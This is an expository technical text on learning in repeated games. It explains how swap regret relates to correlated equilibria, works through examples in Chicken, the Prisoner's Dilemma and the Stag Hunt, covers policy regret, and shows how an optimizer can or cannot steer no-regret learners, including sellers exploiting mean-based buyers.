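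The history of play links the learning algorithms' choices without a mediator, because each algorithm picks its next mixed strategy in response to the same past rounds.

### Why average play approaches correlated equilibrium

Take two players whose mixed strategies in round $t$ are $p_t$ and $q_t$. Their average joint play after $T$ rounds is

$$\sigma_T(a,b) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a)\,q_t(b).$$

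The players randomise independently within each round, but their average joint play across rounds can still be correlated. For example, if two drivers take turns to give way at a junction, we can infer one driver's action on a given day from the other's.

Let $u(a,b)$ be the first player's payoff. The gain $G(a \to a')$ from replacing $a$ by $a'$ wherever the player chose $a$ is, per round,

$$\frac{G(a \to a')}{T} = \sum_{b} \sigma_T(a,b)\,\bigl[u(a',b) - u(a,b)\bigr].$$

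If a mediator drew recommendations from $\sigma_T$, the right-hand side would also be the player's gain from playing $a'$ whenever the mediator recommended $a$. So $\sigma_T$ is a correlated equilibrium if no such gain is positive for either player, that is, if both players have zero swap regret. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no sum $\sum_a G(a \to a')$ is positive for either player, that is, if neither has positive external regret. Hartline proves both equivalences this way.

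The result carries over to regret that only vanishes in the limit, because the gains depend continuously on $\sigma_T$. If both players' swap regret per round goes to zero, every limit point of $\sigma_T$ satisfies all the equilibrium conditions, so the distance from $\sigma_T$ to the set of correlated equilibria goes to zero. Conversely, if that distance goes to zero, so do the gains. Average play may keep moving without settling on one equilibrium. For a finite number of rounds, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024) state in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* that average play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, with error at most the largest swap regret per round of any player.

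Minimising external regret gives a much weaker guarantee. The alternation between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors) in the first section is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) points out that coarse correlated equilibria can even include strictly dominated actions, which do worse than a particular alternative whatever the opponents do.

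This can happen in the same rock-paper-scissors game if each action also has a spoiled version. Spoiled Rock counts as Rock but lowers the payoff of whoever plays it by 1. Suppose both players use only spoiled actions and spread their play evenly over the six combinations that are not ties. Each averages -1. Any fixed unspoiled action would have tied a third of the time and averaged -2, so neither player has external regret. Yet each player could have earned 1 more in every round by playing the unspoiled version of the same action, so each has swap regret of 1 per round. Strictly dominated actions like these have probability zero in a correlated equilibrium.

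### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Row dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Row swerves | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3. Daring and swerving then both have an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, and the drivers crash in one round out of nine on average.

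A mediator can do better by choosing with equal probability among the three outcomes without a crash. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and obeys because daring gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, and obeys because swerving then averages 4 and daring averages 3.5. Each driver averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

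Other correlated equilibria have higher or lower average payoffs than this. If both drivers swerve half the time and each dares alone a quarter of the time, the average is 5.25, the highest possible for the two drivers together. If each dares alone two fifths of the time and they crash the remaining fifth, the average is 3.6, the lowest possible. This is still an equilibrium because neither driver gains by disobeying. A driver told to dare faces a swerving opponent with probability 2/3, so daring and swerving both have an expected payoff of 14/3. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will dare, so daring would cause a crash.

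No-swap-regret learners can end up at any of these equilibria. Suppose both drivers follow a shared timetable whose frequencies match the bad equilibrium, and each switches permanently to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm if the other departs from it. While both follow the timetable, neither has any lasting regret. If one departs, the other driver's fallback algorithm keeps that driver's regret low from then on. Both drivers are therefore using no-swap-regret algorithms, but they still crash in a fifth of all rounds.

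### What low regret does not promise

The guarantee concerns average play, so the players' actions need not settle down. Hartline gives an example in rock-paper-scissors with the penalty for ties. Starting from (Rock, Scissors), the players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current action. Play moves through (Rock, Paper), (Scissors, Paper), (Scissors, Rock), (Paper, Rock) and (Paper, Scissors), then returns to the start and repeats indefinitely. It visits the six combinations without ties equally often, and the even mixture of those six is a correlated equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* describes a setting in which play is chaotic even though replicator dynamics, a continuous-time model from evolutionary game theory, keeps every player's total swap regret bounded. Average play in that setting still approaches a correlated equilibrium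 at a rate of $1/T$.

The average also need not be a Nash equilibrium. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. They then tie a third of the time, which gives each an expected payoff of -2. The cycle avoids ties and gives each an average payoff of 0. A learning rule that quickly reached a Nash equilibrium in every game would be a fast way to compute one, and computer scientists have strong evidence that no such method exists, even for two-player games. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute because they are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities.

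The difference in difficulty carries over to Markov games, where the players' actions also change the situation they face next. In *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, Mu, Chen and Jia (2026) give a method for agents to learn both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria without communicating. Their bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the number of actions for coarse correlated equilibria and with the square of that number for correlated equilibria.

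Low swap regret doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium either. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a Stag Hunt in which two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria with zero swap regret, but hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above 2/3. Two learners that start by choosing each option half the time will average 0.65 from hare and 0.55 from stag, so they will move towards the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare.

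### Learners that play against copies of themselves

In the special case of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium strategy if both players have no external regret. The strategies they use in particular rounds can still circle the equilibrium for ever.

Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024) show in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* that low swap regret stops the circling when the game is also symmetric, so that both players have the same actions and prospects, and both run the same algorithm from the same starting point. In almost all such games, both players are then close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

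The proof has three steps. Because the two learners are identical, they use the same mixed strategy $x_t$ in every round. Because they have no swap regret, their average joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and Paes Leme and colleagues prove that almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one, in which both players independently use some strategy $y$. It follows that the average of $x_t(i)$ approaches $y(i)$ for each action $i$, and the average of $x_t(i)^2$, the probability that both choose $i$, approaches $y(i)^2$. Therefore

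$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(x_t(i)-y(i)\bigr)^2 \;\longrightarrow\; y(i)^2 - 2y(i)^2 + y(i)^2 = 0,$$

and $x_t$ can be far from $y$ only in a vanishing share of rounds.

Minimising external regret is not enough for this argument. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie scores zero. Two copies of exponential weights each used the three actions equally often on average, but each of the three ties had a frequency of 0.120, while each of the other six outcomes had a frequency of 0.105. With two copies of Blum and Mansour's algorithm, all nine outcomes had a frequency of 0.111, as they would under independent play.

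However, the result depends on both players starting from the same mixed strategy and on the game being symmetric. The two copies of Blum and Mansour's algorithm did not converge when they started from different mixed strategies. Matching pennies is not symmetric, because only one player wants the coins to match. Each player has only two actions, so exponential weights has low swap regret as well as low external regret, but its play still moves away from equilibrium chaotically. Even when the result holds, an algorithm may play arbitrarily in a vanishing share of rounds without building up regret, so there is no guarantee about any particular late round. The conditions for the result are much more likely to hold when a program trains against a copy of itself than between separately designed agents in a market.

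Paes Leme and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee low swap regret if it ignores the order of past events, as exponential weights does by using only each action's total payoff. Suppose a learner earns 1 for matching its opponent's choice among three actions and 0 otherwise, and the opponent plays action 1 for a third of the game, then action 2, then action 3. A learner that plays the action with the highest total payoff so far plays action 1 through the first two stretches, because action 2 only catches up at the end of the second. It then plays action 2 while the opponent plays action 3. It has matched a third of the time, as any fixed action would have, so it has no external regret. But if it had played action 3 whenever it played action 2, it would have matched the opponent throughout the last stretch, so its swap regret is about 1/3 per round.

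### When some players depart from the algorithm

If all players are known to be learning, they can reach equilibrium faster than the general bounds imply. Other learners change their strategies gradually, so last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. Algorithms that use this forecast within Blum and Mansour's reduction keep each player's total swap regret over $T$ rounds to order $\log T$, instead of the usual $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

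This speed depends on everyone following the algorithm. Tsuchiya and colleagues ask what happens when players sometimes do something else. They measure the departure $C_i$ of player $i$ by adding up, over all rounds, the distance between the mixed strategy that the algorithm prescribed and the one the player used, which is at most 2 in any round. For a fixed number of players and actions, their algorithm keeps the swap regret of player $i$ to order

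$$\log T + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k C_k \,\log T} + C_i .$$

A player's swap regret can rise by the full amount of its own departures from the algorithm, but it grows only with the square root of other players' departures. Suppose one player ignores the algorithm for 1,000 rounds out of a million, so its departure is at most 2,000. Its own swap regret may rise by 2,000, but the others' rises by only about 170, again leaving out constants. Average play is still a correlated equilibrium to within about 0.002 per round.

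If one player ignores the algorithm throughout, the others' total regret still grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, so they still satisfy their own conditions for a correlated equilibrium. The player who ignores the algorithm may not satisfy theirs, and then average play may not be an equilibrium.

Tsuchiya and colleagues see this difference as a reason for each player to follow the algorithm. It would be a good reason if higher regret always meant lower earnings, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma higher regret can mean higher earnings.

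### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Each of two players can cooperate or defect, with the following payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Replacing defection with cooperation never helps, so the row player's swap regret per round is

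$$2\,\sigma_T(\text{cooperate}, \text{cooperate}) + \sigma_T(\text{cooperate}, \text{defect}).$$

Constant mutual cooperation therefore has a swap regret of 2 per round. A player's swap regret per round is at least the share of rounds in which it cooperates, so a no-swap-regret learner must defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, and the average payoffs of two such learners approach 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation.

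The same holds against an opponent that would reward cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 per round. A no-swap-regret learner almost always defects, so tit-for-tat almost always defects too, and the learner's average payoff falls to 1. Liu and colleagues make the same point with all payoffs divided by five, where two tit-for-tat players have an external regret of 0.4 per round, equivalent to 2 here.

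Since the players have only two actions, low external regret is also enough to rule out cooperation. In larger games, low swap regret is a stricter requirement. It rules out every strictly dominated action, whereas the players with the spoiled actions could keep using them without any external regret.

The regret calculation gives a gain of 2 per round from defecting against tit-for-tat because it holds the opponent's moves fixed, crediting defection with 5 in every round in which the opponent cooperated. A player who kept defecting would actually collect 5 only once, since the opponent would defect from the next round on. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object to regret on these grounds in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*.

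A learner can lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, a player that always defects against tit-for-tat makes its opponent defect from the second round on, so cooperating in any later round would have earned 0 instead of 1. The player has zero regret but earns only about a third of what it would have earned by always cooperating.

### The folk theorem

Repeating a game can support cooperation. By the folk theorem for infinitely repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax value, the lowest average payoff the others can hold it to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax value is 1, because a player can always get at least that much by defecting.

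The proof uses threats. The players agree on a pattern of play, and if one departs from it, the others punish that player from then on by holding it to its minimax value. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round, and each discounts payoffs by a factor $\delta$ per round. Cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round, or $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ in total. Cooperation is at least as good if $\delta$ is 1/2 or more.

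Such threats can also support lopsided outcomes. Suppose the row player defects in every second round while the column player always cooperates, and the row player threatens to defect forever if the column player ever defects. The row player averages 4 and the column player 1.5. A patient column player does better to comply, because permanent defection would leave it with at most 1 per round.

Unlike the theorem on correlated equilibrium, the folk theorem assumes that a player weighs a deviation together with the punishment it would bring. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) contrasts the folk theorem with guarantees for a particular learning process, which involve no planned punishments or unlimited patience but cover only deviations that do not adapt to the course of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the folk theorem allows a range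 of average payoffs, whereas low swap regret for both players allows only mutual defection.

### Policy regret

Policy regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, with the opponent's reactions included. Write $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the payoff in round $t$ after the player has chosen $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Then

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

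Against tit-for-tat, the two measures favour opposite behaviour, as the long-run averages show.

| Play against tit-for-tat | Payoff per round | Swap regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Policy regret has the drawback that no learner can keep it low against every opponent. In the 2012 proof, an adversary picks an action $y$ that the learner plays in the first round with some positive probability $p$. If the learner plays $y$ in that round, every action gives a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action gives zero loss. The learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is about $pT$, while a player that always chose some other action would have lost nothing. Nothing the learner does after the first round can reduce its loss. Its external regret is zero, because all actions give the same loss in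 each round.

A player can achieve low policy regret against an opponent whose behaviour depends only on the player's last $m$ moves. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks longer than $m$ rounds, repeat one action throughout each block, and give an ordinary learning algorithm only the block's average payoff. The opponent's reactions to earlier blocks then affect at most the first $m$ rounds of each block. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of 100 rounds, a block of cooperation after a block of defection earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 99, an average of 2.97. A block of defection after a block of cooperation earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.04. The algorithm learns to cooperate because cooperation has the higher average payoff.

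This takes longer than ordinary learning. An algorithm whose external regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ becomes one whose policy regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Arora and colleagues extend the method to swap regret. The behaviour that low swap regret rules out therefore depends on what counts as a round. A learner can have almost no swap regret when each round is a block of 100 games, but a swap regret of nearly 2 when each round is a single game.

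*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner cannot always avoid both external regret and policy regret. The proof uses a player with two actions, $A$ and $B$. If the player chose $A$ in both of the last two rounds, $A$ pays 1/2 and $B$ pays 1. Otherwise both pay 0. Always playing $A$ earns 1/2 per round but also has external regret of 1/2 per round, because $B$ would have paid 1 each time. To avoid that regret, the player must choose $B$ nearly every time it pays 1. Each time, the player then needs two more rounds of $A$ before either action pays again, so it averages at most 1/3 per round.

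Such payoffs might come from an opponent trying to cause regret. The conflict disappears when players pursue their own interests with standard learning algorithms. Exponential weights, for example, is stable, meaning that changing the last few observations barely alters its next mixed strategy. If both players use stable algorithms with no external regret, both also have vanishing policy regret, because neither reacts much to the other's last few moves. So if two such learners defect against each other, neither could have done better alone by cooperating for a few rounds. They do worse than two tit-for-tat players because of the combination of algorithms they use.

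Mutual tit-for-tat also leaves no policy regret, because a player's payoff would fall from 3 to 1 if it switched to constant defection. So low policy regret allows cooperation but does not require it. The 2018 paper shows that the outcomes compatible with low policy regret, which it calls policy equilibria, include every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game and some other outcomes. It leaves open what happens when the comparison includes swap functions as well as fixed actions.

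Liu and colleagues go further by comparing the player with alternatives that themselves respond to the history of play. By their measure, a player in a tit-for-tat pair could have gained only by defecting in the last round, which would have added 2 to its total under the payoffs above. But they prove that this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the opponent has perfect memory. Restricting the opponent's memory to the last round isn't enough to prevent this, because it can store information about the past in its own latest move.

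Their positive results therefore assume that the influence of past moves fades quickly, and that an opponent always has some chance of playing any action it ever uses, whatever has happened before. Exact tit-for-tat fails the second condition, since one defection takes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. The theory thus offers a way to learn cooperation, but only with opponents that meet both conditions. In simulations of the Stag Hunt, a simplified version of their method led players to the better equilibrium more often.

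### Threats, collusion and useful cooperation

Conditional threats don't work on a no-swap-regret learner, because it ignores how opponents react. In the lopsided arrangement above, the column player always cooperates under threat of punishment. Its swap regret is 2 in the rounds when the row player cooperates and 1 in the others, or 1.5 on average. A no-swap-regret learner in its place would soon defect despite the threat. An opponent that knows this has no reason to make the threat, but one that doesn't may carry it out, and the learner then earns 1 instead of 1.5.

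An opponent that commits to one action can still exploit the learner. If a driver in Chicken dares in every round, a learner that also dares has a swap regret of 2 per round, so it learns to swerve. The committed driver then gets 7 per round and the learner gets 2. For the same reason, the learner cannot keep up a punishment that lowers its own payoff in every round.

Preventing cooperation can benefit people outside the game. Two sellers choosing between a high and a low price may face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price. Hartline notes that it is easy to write algorithms that look for such an arrangement and maintain it. Low swap regret rules it out, so customers pay less, and economists have therefore considered requiring low swap regret of pricing algorithms.

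If the players are instead two fishing fleets that share a stock, cooperation means leaving enough fish to breed, and nobody gains when it fails. Swap regret depends only on the players' own payoffs, so it is the same in both cases. This gives an agent that can choose its algorithm a reason to prefer one that can respond to tit-for-tat.

No-swap-regret learners can still cooperate if the payoffs within each round make it worthwhile. Suppose the two fleets sign an enforceable agreement with a fine of 2.5 for each defection. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 2.5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields -1.5 and cooperating yields 0. Cooperation is now the better action in every round, so algorithms that would have depleted the stock without the fine learn to preserve it.

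## Why an opponent cannot gain by steering the agent

A driver who dares in every round of Chicken earns 7 per round against a learner, which is that driver's Stackelberg value. Opponents can earn close to their Stackelberg value in nearly every game. Deng and colleagues proved that a player can earn almost this much per round against any learner with no external regret by repeating its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly the learner's best. Their proof assumes only that none of the learner's actions is matched or beaten by a mixture of its other actions no matter what the opponent does.

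An opponent might try to earn more by changing its behaviour over time. An optimizer is an opponent that knows the learner's algorithm and plays the best long-run strategy against it. An algorithm is manipulable if, in some game, an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. Exponential weights is manipulable, but no-swap-regret algorithms are not.

### How an optimizer steers an ordinary learner

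Exponential weights is a mean-based algorithm, meaning it almost never plays an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. If an action's total past payoff trails the best by more than $\gamma T$, the algorithm plays it with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this class and showed that it includes many standard algorithms.

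Deng and colleagues steer such a learner in the following game. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Down | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Down against Right, but a learner that expects Down prefers Mid. Suppose the optimizer commits to playing Up with probability $p$ and the learner plays its best response. When $p$ is below 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the optimizer gets -2. When $p$ is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the optimizer gets $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0. For higher $p$, the learner plays Left and the optimizer gets 0. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

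Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the last 500. An idealised mean-based learner, which always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, behaves as follows.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50, -500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0, -450, 0 | 0 |
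| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | -450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Mid's total payoff is so low after the first 500 rounds that it catches up with Right's only at the very end. Until then the learner plays Right against Down, and the optimizer averages 0.9 per round. Exponential weights switches between actions more gradually, which lowers the optimizer's payoff. With a learning rate of $\sqrt{(\ln 3)/1000}$ (about 0.033), the optimizer's expected total is roughly 475. In longer games the transitions take up a smaller share of the rounds, and the optimizer's average approaches 0.9.

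The learner earns 0 in total. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so its external regret is 0. But if it had played Mid whenever it played Right, it would have gained 1 in each of 450 rounds, so its swap regret is 450.

The learner would also have earned 0 if the optimizer had committed to its Stackelberg strategy. Manipulability concerns what the opponent gains, and the opponent can gain without the learner losing anything.

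Steering fails in two kinds of game even when the learner only minimises external regret. In constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the learner does about as well as a best response to the optimizer's average play, so the optimizer gets no more than its Stackelberg value. When the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. For other games, Deng and colleagues treat steering as a navigation problem. The learner's position is the total payoff each of its actions would have earned so far. Each of the optimizer's actions moves that position in a fixed direction, and the learner's response depends on which region it is in. They left open how to compute the best route.

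### Why a no-swap-regret learner escapes

Blum and Mansour's algorithm has a separate component for each action, which evaluates that action over the rounds in which the learner played it. In the steering game the learner hardly plays Right during the first 500 rounds, so the component for Right has almost no data from them. As Hartline explains, once the learner moves to Right, this component records payoffs of -1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, which puts Mid ahead straight away. If the learner moves on to Mid after 20 rounds, the optimizer earns 40 from those rounds and then loses 2 in each of the remaining 430, for a total of -820.

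A learner is protected from steering by sorting its experience by its own actions. Forgetting old data is not enough, as *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) shows with projected gradient ascent. This algorithm moves the learner's mixed strategy a small step towards the actions that just did well. It has low external regret on every interval of rounds, so old data cannot mislead it for long. Yet in a game with three actions for each player, an optimizer that changes its action whenever the learner's strategy reaches a pure action earns about 1/2 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

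### A limit on what the optimizer can earn

Deng and colleagues proved that no optimizer can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. Hartline's version of the proof also gives the size of any temporary gain.

Let $V$ be the Stackelberg value. For each action $b$ of the learner, let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner plays $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the frequencies of the optimizer's actions in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be the average amount per round that the learner would have gained in those rounds from the best replacement for $b$. The learner's swap regret per round is then

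$$r = \sum_b \beta_b\,\rho_b .$$

Let $F_b(\rho)$ be the most the optimizer can earn from a fixed mixed strategy against which $b$ is within $\rho$ of being a best response. The frequencies $\alpha^b$ form such a strategy for $\rho = \rho_b$, so the optimizer averages at most $F_b(\rho_b)$ in the rounds when the learner plays $b$.

When $\rho$ is zero, $b$ has to be an exact best response, so $F_b(0)$ is at most $V$ by the definition of the Stackelberg value. As $\rho$ increases, $F_b$ rises along a finite number of straight segments, because it is the solution to a linear programme in which $\rho$ only loosens the constraints. Some constant $C$, which depends only on the payoff table, therefore satisfies $F_b(\rho) \le V + C\rho$ for every action. This includes actions that are never best responses, since no strategy meets the condition for them until $\rho$ reaches some positive level.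 Averaging over the learner's actions gives

$$\text{optimizer's average payoff} \;\le\; \sum_b \beta_b F_b(\rho_b) \;\le\; \sum_b \beta_b\,(V + C\rho_b) \;=\; V + C\,r .$$

If swap regret per round goes to zero, so does the optimizer's advantage.

In the steering game, $C$ is 2. Right is within $\rho$ of a best response if the optimizer plays Up with probability at least $(1-\rho)/2$, and the optimizer then gets at most $2\rho$. The idealised learner's swap regret was 0.45 per round, so the bound is $2 \times 0.45 = 0.9$. The optimizer earned this amount.

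External regret gives no such bound because it restricts only the optimizer's average play over the whole game. In the example, the optimizer played Up half the time and Down half the time, and Right is a best response to that average. But the learner played Right only in rounds when the optimizer played Down.

An optimizer that starts without knowing its Stackelberg strategy can also find it in fewer interactions against a no-swap-regret learner. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the number needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game, whereas it can grow exponentially against some mean-based learners.

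### How slowly the protection can arrive

The constant $C$ can be very large. Hartline gives the following game, in which $e$ is a small positive number and the optimizer's payoff is again listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, $e$ |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Right is better for the learner whenever the optimizer plays Up with positive probability, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But when the learner plays Left against Up, it loses only $e$ and the optimizer gains 1. A swap regret of $r$ per round can therefore give the optimizer $r/e$, so the constant is $1/e$.

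Suppose $e$ is 0.01, the optimizer always plays Up, and the learner uses exponential weights with a learning rate of $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/T}$. With only two actions, this learner has no swap regret in the long run. Yet the optimizer averages about 0.40 per round over 10,000 rounds, and still averages 0.08 over a million, because the learner gains so little by switching from Left that it does so slowly.

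Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues point out in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) that swap regret is not an exact measure of how far an optimizer can manipulate a learner. Multiplying all the learner's payoffs by 100 would multiply its swap regret by 100 without changing its best responses or what the optimizer can earn. They instead measure the distance between average joint play and the nearest joint distribution in which the learner has no swap regret. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions and payoffs between -1 and 1, the optimizer's gain over its Stackelberg value is at most $\sqrt{mn}$ times this distance.

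### High swap regret always leaves an opening

Every algorithm that is safe from steering must have low swap regret, as Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If an algorithm has swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds.

Their proof constructs the game from the bad sequence. Let $r_t(j)$ be the payoff of the learner's action $j$ in round $t$ of the sequence, and let $\phi$ be the swap function that would have gained the learner $R$. The optimizer has one action for each round. If it plays action $t$ and the learner plays $j$, the learner gets $r_t(j)$ and the optimizer gets

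$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,r_t(\phi(j)) - r_t(j)\,\bigr],$$

which is half of what the learner would have gained by swapping. By playing its actions in order, the optimizer reproduces the bad sequence and earns $R/2$. If it commits to a fixed strategy instead, the learner best-responds, so no replacement can help the learner and the optimizer's payoff is at most 0. Mansour and colleagues then reduce the number of the optimizer's actions to $2^N$ for a learner with $N$ actions, however long the game.

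In the steering game, the profitable swap replaces Right with Mid, so this recipe gives the optimizer payoffs of -1/2 for Up and 1/2 for Down when the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The optimizer gets 1/2 in each of the 450 rounds in which it plays Down and the learner plays Right, for a total of 225, which is half of the learner's swap regret.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that an optimizer can gain by steering a learner that fails to keep swap regret low, even if the learner's payoffs are fixed and only the optimizer's vary. The joint distributions in which the learner has no swap regret form a convex set. If an optimizer can bring about an average outcome outside that set, a plane separates the outcome from the set. The plane defines a payoff table under which the optimizer prefers this outcome to everything in the set, including its best Stackelberg outcome. A learner that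 does not know its opponent's payoffs therefore needs low swap regret to be sure that the opponent cannot gain by steering it, though a weaker guarantee may be enough if it does know them.

### A seller that takes the whole surplus

The study of steering began with auctions. In Braverman and colleagues' model, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item changes at random each round, and only the buyer sees it. The buyer runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each possible value.

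In the paper's main example, the buyer's value for the item is 1/4 in half of all rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who must use the same rule in every round can do no better than posting a fixed price. Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all bring in an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The items are worth a total of 600 to the buyer over those rounds.

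Suppose the seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0 or 1, and a bid of 1 always wins. The winner pays nothing in the first 600 rounds and 1 in each of the last 600. The three copies of the algorithm respond differently.

- The copy for value 1 always bids 1, since it never pays more than the item is worth to it.
- The copy for value 1/2 gains 1/2 per round while the item is free and then loses 1/2 per round. Its total for bidding 1 only falls to zero in the last round, so it also keeps bidding 1.
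- The copy for value 1/4 gains 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4 per round. Its total reaches zero after round 800, and it stops buying.

The seller earns 200 from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 from the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would bring in.

The seller can get arbitrarily close to the full 600 by offering more bids and staggering the free and expensive periods. In Braverman and colleagues' model, the seller can fix the whole scheme in advance, and the same scheme works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

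The scheme relies on luring the buyer into bidding more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids is safer, but the seller can still earn more than it would with a fixed price. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins at a price of 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins at a price of 1/4 only after round 400. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 to the end, because the total surplus from bidding 1/4 does not catch up until round 1,200. The seller earns 350.

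Braverman and colleagues also designed an algorithm that protects the buyer. In the first scheme, the copy for value 1/2 would have done better to imitate the copy for value 1/4, which stopped buying after round 800. Their algorithm therefore gives each copy the additional option of imitating the copies for lower values. A buyer with no regret about these options could not have done better by acting as if its value were lower. A truthful auction, in which buyers have no reason to misstate their values, must satisfy the same condition, and no truthful auction with a single buyer earns more than the best fixed price. The seller's advantage over a fixed price therefore disappears in the long run.

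### When a strategy is a plan

Each copy in the auction had only two possible bids and no external regret, so it also had no swap regret, but the seller could still steer the buyer. Mansour and colleagues likewise show that, in games where the learner has private information, minimising swap regret separately for each piece of information does not prevent manipulation.

This is because a strategy in such a game is a plan that specifies an action for every value the buyer might have. With two bids and three values, there are eight plans. The buyer would have done better by bidding at one value as they did at another, but swaps within a single value can't make that change. The same problem arises in games with several stages, such as poker, because strategies there are also plans.

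Treating every plan as a separate action would prevent steering, but with 10 bids and 20 values there are $10^{20}$ plans. Learners therefore usually choose an action at random for each value, without specifying probabilities for whole plans. This makes it unclear what a swap would replace. Suppose a buyer with two possible values buys half the time at each value. This could be an even mixture of "always buy" and "never buy", or of "buy only at the low value" and "buy only at the high value". A swap function that replaces only "never buy" changes the first mixture but not the second.

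Mansour and colleagues proposed two generalisations of swap regret, called linear swap regret and polytope swap regret. A learner must keep linear swap regret low to prevent manipulation, but this is not always sufficient, whereas keeping polytope swap regret low is. To calculate polytope swap regret, we divide the learner's behaviour in each round into plans in whichever way makes the final regret smallest.

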